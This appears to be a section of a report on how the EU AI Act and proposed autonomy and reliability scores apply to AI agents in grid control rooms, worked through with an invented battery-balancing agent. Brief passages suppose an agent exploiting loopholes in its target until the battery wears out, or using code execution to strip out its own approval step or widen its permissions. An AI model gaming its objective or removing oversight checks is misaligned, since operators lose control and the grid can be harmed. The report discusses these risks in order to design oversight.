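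Whether an agent is high-risk also depends on two conditions unrelated to its behaviour. First, the company must be one that its government has officially identified as critical, so the same agent could be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local one. Second, the classification depends on whether an independent backup would prevent the harm. A conventional relay might count as such a backup for an agent that disconnects damaged lines, but it would not protect a repair crew from an agent that reconnects a line at the wrong time.

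The European Commission would assess linked components as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly includes agentic systems. Splitting the switching agent into a planner and a separate program that operates the breakers would therefore not exempt the developer from the high-risk rules. Osogami's action graphs deal with the same problem by counting the agents' actions together.

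The Commission interprets the critical-infrastructure category as excluding the safety components of nuclear energy production, which other laws cover. An agent that controlled a reactor would therefore fall outside the category, but one that switched the plant's ordinary electrical equipment might fall within it.

### What high-risk status requires

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, document the design, build in automatic logging and give users clear instructions. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, the developer must assess whether it meets these requirements. The developer of a grid agent can do this assessment itself, without the independent certification that Feng and colleagues propose.

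Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The developer must build in the necessary measures or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". In practice, the people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

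| What Article 14 requires | Example for the switching agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | Engineers know that nobody has tested it in a severe storm |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases where the agent is confidently wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | The screen shows which homes would lose power |
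| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | An engineer can reject a plan or switch by hand |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | A stop control leaves the breakers in a safe position |

Under Article 14, the only actions that generally need human confirmation are those based on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition. Two people must verify the identification separately. Developers of other systems can choose approval triggers like those the Financial Stability Board recommends, a time-limited veto, or just a stop control, as long as they can justify the choice.

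This flexibility suits a grid, where some actions happen too fast for a person to approve and others are too dangerous to leave to a stop control. But Article 14 does not specify how much more oversight a more autonomous system needs. Safin and Balta distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft record, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment. They stress that whether an action is reversible does not depend on who authorised it. A developer could therefore let the agent prepare a switching plan alone, but require an engineer's approval before it operates a breaker where an error could injure someone.

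The electricity company must follow the instructions for using the system, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

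| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including grids and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind the developer of a grid agent. Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. The European Parliament and Council let a developer who has sold one unit before then keep selling others of the same type and model under the same exemption.

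The exemption rewards companies that launch early and then avoid major changes. If switching to a better model would make an agent safer but count as a significant change, the developer has a reason to keep the old one. Most agents depend on models that their suppliers soon replace, so few are likely to keep the exemption for long.

### The threshold for computing power

The second test applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie most agents. A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

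The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue against the classification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. These duties do not prevent a power company or a bank from using the model.

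The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by applying the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, computing power, capabilities and number of users. Capabilities include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says either can be decisive.

A model's autonomy is not clearly defined, since Feng and colleagues' research agent uses the same model at all five levels of autonomy. The Commission would probably have to assess what the model can do without help, as METR's time horizons do.

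The two grid agents share a model, so they fall on the same side of the compute threshold. The threshold also does not account for abilities that agents gain after training, as Osogami objects. The Commission can change the threshold, but no value would solve either problem.

Under non-binding Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues describe, a company that adapts a model takes on a model developer's responsibilities for it only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ further operations. An electricity company that trained the model on its switching records would use far less, even if the training made the model much more likely to act without human approval.

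### Who knows what an agent will do

Rules on use place many duties on organisations that did not build the agent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation usually assumes these organisations can foresee and control the risks of their work. With an agent, the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, which weakens both assumptions. Their study, partly funded by Microsoft, covered the AI Act, UK rules on online platforms and finance, and data protection law.

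The developer of the model behind the switching agent knows how the model tends to fail but has never seen this grid. A second company turns the model into a switching product and knows what control rooms generally need. The electricity company knows its own lines but may not know about the model's failures, because suppliers keep some information confidential. Choices that were each reasonable may also be dangerous in combination.

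Reed and colleagues also point out that companies have a perverse incentive to monitor their agents less, because close monitoring creates evidence of their own breaches, while barely looking lets them plead ignorance. They criticise the AI Act for encouraging box-ticking, since an inspector can confirm that a developer tested and documented a system without judging whether this made it any safer. In their view, the Act's detailed processes are too rigid for some uses, and its categories miss risks that nobody anticipated in 2024.

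They propose several remedies:

- **Bring suppliers into the rules.** Regulators could require companies to obtain information and access from their AI suppliers by contract, as UK financial firms already must when they outsource important work. The UK can also regulate suppliers directly if their failure could threaten the financial system.
- **Set a standard for decisions.** Where no better measure exists, an AI system should perform at least as well as a person in the same situation.
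- **Supervise systems while they run.** Reviewers would have live access to logs and possibly the power to suspend a system. Most of this supervision would have to be automated.
- **Restrict agents technically.** Reviewing decisions afterwards is not enough, so the software should prevent an agent from going beyond what its user expects.

The last remedy is the most useful for a power company because it requires less knowledge of the model. An engineer does not need to predict everything an agent might attempt if a separate control stops the agent from reconnecting a line under repair.

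The human standard is less suitable for an agent that acts much more often than people do. Suppose engineers make one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 switching operations and carry out 2,000 a year. They would average one such mistake every five years. An agent with the same error rate would make 20 a year if it carried out 200,000 operations. Reed and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar models may behave alike, so several companies could make the same mistake at once. A regulator should therefore limit the expected number of accidents as well as the error rate.

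Live supervision would not remove the problem of knowledge either, because an automated supervisor has to know what a dangerous action looks like.

Nannini and colleagues focus more on what developers should do under the existing rules. They say developers should first list all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. This resembles the list of permitted actions in Osogami's proposal, but it is meant to show which laws apply. They also want limits on an agent's access to be enforced outside the model, so that the model cannot widen its own permissions.

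The paper argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift, meaning changes in its behaviour as it gathers memories and responds to feedback. If this is right, the Act will keep some agents out of electricity grids once the high-risk rules apply, even without an agency threshold. Exclusion would depend on whether the developer can account for the agent's changes, so a very autonomous agent with stable, well-recorded behaviour might pass.

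### The case for regulating by use

Regulating by use avoids most of the difficulty of measuring agency. Nobody has to choose weights for four characteristics, train a probe or decide whether an agent belongs at Level 3 or Level 4. The rules can stay the same when developers change how agents work. They also cover harmful systems that would score low on any scale of agency, such as a program that wrongly rates people as bad credit risks and leaves the final decision to a bank clerk.

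The approach also accounts for the very different tasks one design can perform. In Nannini and colleagues' comparison, an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meetings may use the same underlying technology, but only the first can unfairly deny someone a job. An agency threshold could easily treat the two agents alike despite this difference.

The main weakness is that the Act relies on the developer to state what a system is for. Carmakers can design just below Level 3 because the driving automation levels rely on declared intent in the same way. The Act limits evasion by placing the developer's duties on any company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

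General-purpose agents are hard to regulate under this arrangement because their developers may not know what customers will do with them. Nannini and colleagues say these developers should either exclude high-risk uses through both contracts and technical restrictions, or design for the strictest rules they can reasonably foresee. A contract alone is cheaper, but it does not stop a customer from connecting the agent to a circuit breaker.

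The list also has gaps. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose risks at least comparable to those already listed. An agent that pays a company's suppliers does not fit any of these areas well, so covering it would probably require amending the Act, no matter how much money the agent can move without human approval.

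## One control-room agent scored by every measure

Under the AI Act, the status of an agent in an electricity control room depends mainly on its purpose. The proposed measures of agency and autonomy depend instead on how the agent acts, who supervises it and what its model is like. Applying all of them to one invented agent makes it easier to see what each would miss.

### The agent

An electricity company uses the agent to help balance supply and demand on a regional grid. The agent controls a 200-megawatt battery and runs on a model that the company rents from a developer. Its five tools let it read the grid's sensors, read the battery's charge, fetch a weather forecast from an outside supplier, write a report for the operators and set the battery's output. It cannot add other tools.

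The agent may set the battery's output to 50 megawatts or less by itself, but needs an operator's approval for anything higher. The limit applies to total output, so the agent can't reach 200 megawatts with four instructions of 50. After at most 40 actions, it sends the operators a report and waits for one of them to restart it.

### The scores

| Measure | Score | Reason, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
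| Underspecification | Medium | Operators set the goal; the agent decides when to use the battery and how much |
| Directness of impact | High up to 50 MW, low above | An operator stands between the agent and the battery only above 50 MW |
| Goal-directedness | High | It works towards a measurable target, a steady grid frequency |
| Long-term planning | Medium | Energy it uses now will not be available for the evening peak |
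| Action count | 40 | Every tool call counts, including readings |
| User's role | Level 4, approver | This is the designed level; a tested level needs success rates with and without help |
| Code: actions | Middle | It has ready-made tools only |
| Code: environment | Lower | It can reach only the control network and the weather supplier |
| Code: orchestration | Middle | It chooses the order of its actions but has to stop at 40 |
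| Code: human in the loop | Middle | It consults a person about some actions and at the stop |
| Code: observability | Lower | Its reports explain its actions to the operators |
| Preference rigidity, independent operation, goal persistence | None | An assessor needs the model's activations, which only the developer can read, and probes trained on them |
| Turn length, interruptions, approval rate | None yet | These need logs from the company and the developer, which do not exist until the agent is at work |

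The grades for the four characteristics are judgements, because Chan and colleagues define no scale. The action count depends on two choices. If readings didn't count, a run of 40 tool calls might include only six or seven actions. If the agent carried on after sending its report, it would have no autonomy limit, because Osogami ends the count only when a person intervenes.

Measures based on usage records can also be calculated in more than one way. Lassiter and Bent list two versions of the human intervention rate, one per task and one per step. If each task takes 40 steps and an operator intervenes once per task, the rate is 100 per cent by task and 2.5 per cent by step.

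The table's most serious gap concerns the battery's limit for unapproved output. If the company raised it from 50 megawatts to 150, the agent could do far more damage by itself, but every score would stay the same except the point at which directness changes. Osogami would make the company declare the limit in its list of permitted actions, where a regulator could see it, but the action count would still be 40.

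### Changing one thing at a time

In the next table, the company makes one change to the original agent and leaves everything else alone.

| Measure | No approval above 50 MW | Unrestricted code execution | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four characteristics | Directness becomes high at any output | Underspecification rises; directness may rise | Underspecification and planning may rise |
| Action count | 40 | 40 | 40 |
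| User's role | Level 4 or 5 | Level 4 | Level 4 by design, perhaps 5 in a test |
| Code attributes | No change | Actions rise from middle to higher | No change |
| Internal dimensions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, and any existing probes need retraining |
| Usage records | Probably fewer interventions | Unknown until it runs | Unknown until it runs |

Removing approval quadruples the power the agent can command by itself, but Cihon and colleagues would still give it the middle grade for human involvement because it consults a person when it stops. The user's role is unclear because restarting the agent may or may not count as approval. Its usage records could look reassuring, since operators intervene less when nobody asks them to. The OECD's four degrees of action autonomy would show the change clearly if the regulator applied them to each action, because the agent would go from low to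 high for outputs above 50 megawatts.

The effect of code execution depends on where the 50-megawatt limit is enforced. If the battery's own controller refuses higher outputs without an operator's approval, the agent can't exceed the limit on its own, whatever code it writes. If the limit is a few lines in a program that the agent's code can alter, adding code execution may also remove the approval step. An inspector therefore has to examine the battery's controller, which is outside the agent's code. The count of 40 is also less informative than before, because one action can now be a long script.

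Replacing the model could affect the agent's behaviour more than any other change, but it alters nothing that an inspector can read from the design. A stronger model may balance the grid better, but it may also exploit more loopholes in its target, for example by switching the battery's output up and down so often that the battery wears out.

### A score from task logs

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a single score for agents that manage supply chains. They calculate it from a log of the agent's tasks:

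AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks the agent created for itself. The consultation rate (CR) is the share of tasks on which it consulted someone else. Each company chooses its own weights, which add up to 1. A company in a highly regulated field might give more weight to consultation.

Suppose the control-room agent handles 20 tasks in a shift. Operators assigned five of them, the agent created the other 15, and it asked for approval on two. IR is 0.75 and CR is 0.1, so with equal weights the score is 0.83. If the agent splits each of its own tasks in two but does the same work and makes the same two approval requests, it has 35 tasks, 30 of them its own, and the score rises to 0.90. A request to release 200 megawatts also counts the same in the score as a question about the format of a report.

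Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. They ran the game 240 times and varied how much one company's agent relied on its user, using instructions based on Feng and colleagues' five levels. The simulated user approved every request.

In a fifth of the runs, that agent was told to leave all decisions to the user, but few scores were low and the average was 0.83. Instructions alone may therefore be a weak way to limit autonomy. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no statistically significant effect on the other two. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability. The experiment did not test whether agents with high scores cause more accidents, which a regulator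 would need to know.

### A score from impact, autonomy and tools

*Recursive Governance* offers a score for deciding how strictly a bank should test an agent:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of points for the agent's tools, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action, capped at 20. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, which has the strictest tests. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and lower scores are in Tier 3.

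The control-room agent's two internal readings earn 0.5 points each, the forecast 1 and the report 2.5. The battery earns 5, since nobody can undo a blackout, so T is 9.5. An impact of 8 seems reasonable. Autonomy is harder to grade. The agent resembles level 3, where people review logs of its actions, but also level 4, where it refers exceptions to them and nobody reviews routine actions. A cautious assessor would choose 4:

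R = 0.6 × (8 × 4) + 0.4 × 9.5 = 19.2 + 3.8 = 23.0

| Version of the agent | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 8 | 4 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 2 |
| No approval above 50 MW | 8 | 5 | 9.5 | 27.8 | 2 |
| Unrestricted code execution | 8 | 4 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 2 |
| Stronger model | 8 | 4 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 2 |

None of the changes moves the agent out of Tier 2. An assessor could reasonably raise the impact to 9 once the agent can use the whole battery, which would bring the score to 30.8 and put the agent in Tier 1. But impact already depends partly on human involvement. The benchmark for 5 is a recommendation to a human decision-maker, and for 10 it is direct control without human confirmation. Removing approval can therefore raise both numbers, which the formula multiplies.

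*Recursive Governance* also claims to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. The proof shows only that tools can't lift an agent out of Tier 3 if its impact and autonomy add almost nothing to its score. If the agent that acts without approval gets four more tools that only read internal data, its score rises from 27.8 to 28.6, which puts it in Tier 1. One of the paper's examples, an agent that estimates the value of collateral, is in Tier 2 only because its tools add 3.2 points to a score of 12.6.

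When the supplier releases a new version of the model, R stays the same, but the paper still requires the bank to suspend the agent until it passes its tests again. The bank also blocks any agent that depends on one that has failed its tests. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent failed, the six that depended on it were blocked, and the other ten kept running. A control room could suspend an agent this way only if it had the kind of fallback that CISA recommends.

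### Why ranks do not multiply

The autonomy levels in *Recursive Governance* are only ranks, like the levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, but the formula treats level 4 as four times level 1 and every step as equal. Going from approval to a timed veto removes the need for approval, while going from level 4 to level 5 only stops the agent from referring exceptions to a person. Yet for an agent with an impact of 8, each change adds 4.8 points.

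The numbering of the levels can decide which agent looks riskier. Suppose one agent has an impact of 9 and acts unless a person vetoes within a set time (level 2), while another has an impact of 5 and a person reviews its logs daily (level 3). Multiplying impact by level gives 18 and 15, so with the same tools the veto agent scores higher. If the levels ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the products would be 9 and 10, and the order would reverse. Starting at 0 is a plausible choice, since J3016 and the NRC's scale both do.

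Trumpler and colleagues avoid this problem because they count tasks, and counts can properly be divided and added. Their difficulty is deciding what qualifies as a task.

The tier is less sensitive than the score to an assessor's judgement. A more lenient assessor might give the control-room agent an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3, and treat a change in the battery's output as reversible. The score would drop from 23.0 to 15.4, but the agent would stay in Tier 2, just above the boundary. If the impact were 6 instead, it would fall to Tier 3. A grid that assigned a tier to each pair of impact and autonomy levels would avoid the arithmetic and let a company see exactly which judgement it was disputing.

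### Reliability that rises with autonomy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses autonomy to determine how reliable an agent must be. A person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect can catch its mistakes, but without that review every mistake has consequences. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without review.

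The control-room agent needs approval to set the battery's output above 50 megawatts but acts alone below that, so the stricter requirement would apply to the smaller outputs. If it changes the output 30 times a day without approval, a success rate of 90 per cent means three bad decisions a day. The requirement for larger outputs should not be much looser, because operators tend to accept a machine's recommendations. If the agent no longer needed approval, the stricter requirement would apply at every output.

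Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, each of which suggests a test for this agent:

- **Consistency.** Give the agent the same grid readings several times and see whether it gets the same result.
- **Robustness.** Let a sensor feed time out, or reorder its data, and see how much performance drops.
- **Predictability.** Check whether the agent is right 95 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence.
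- **Safety.** Record how often it breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are.

Their measure of consistency distinguishes between agents with the same overall success rate. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth scores 1. Engineers would much prefer the second agent, because they can find the task it fails at, perhaps balancing the grid when a sensor is down, and give it to a person.

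Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. But their safety score is also an average, equal to 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 4 per cent of tasks. A control room should therefore set a separate limit for the most severe violations.

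They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general research tasks. Accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Neither kind of task resembles running a grid, and newer models have since appeared, but the results still give the company a good reason to repeat all the reliability tests when it installs a stronger model.

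The paper does not specify how reliable an agent must be at each level of autonomy. A regulator could calculate this from the number of actions the agent takes and the number of accidents the regulator will tolerate. At 30 changes a day, the agent makes about 11,000 a year. Allowing one dangerous change in ten years means a failure rate of about one in 110,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 330,000 independent test runs without a dangerous failure.

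A separate controller with fixed limits could make the target more practical. If it blocked 99 per cent of the agent's dangerous instructions, the agent could meet the same accident target with a failure rate of one in 1,100. The company would need about 3,300 runs without a failure to show that rate. It would also have to test the controller on the kinds of mistake the agent makes.
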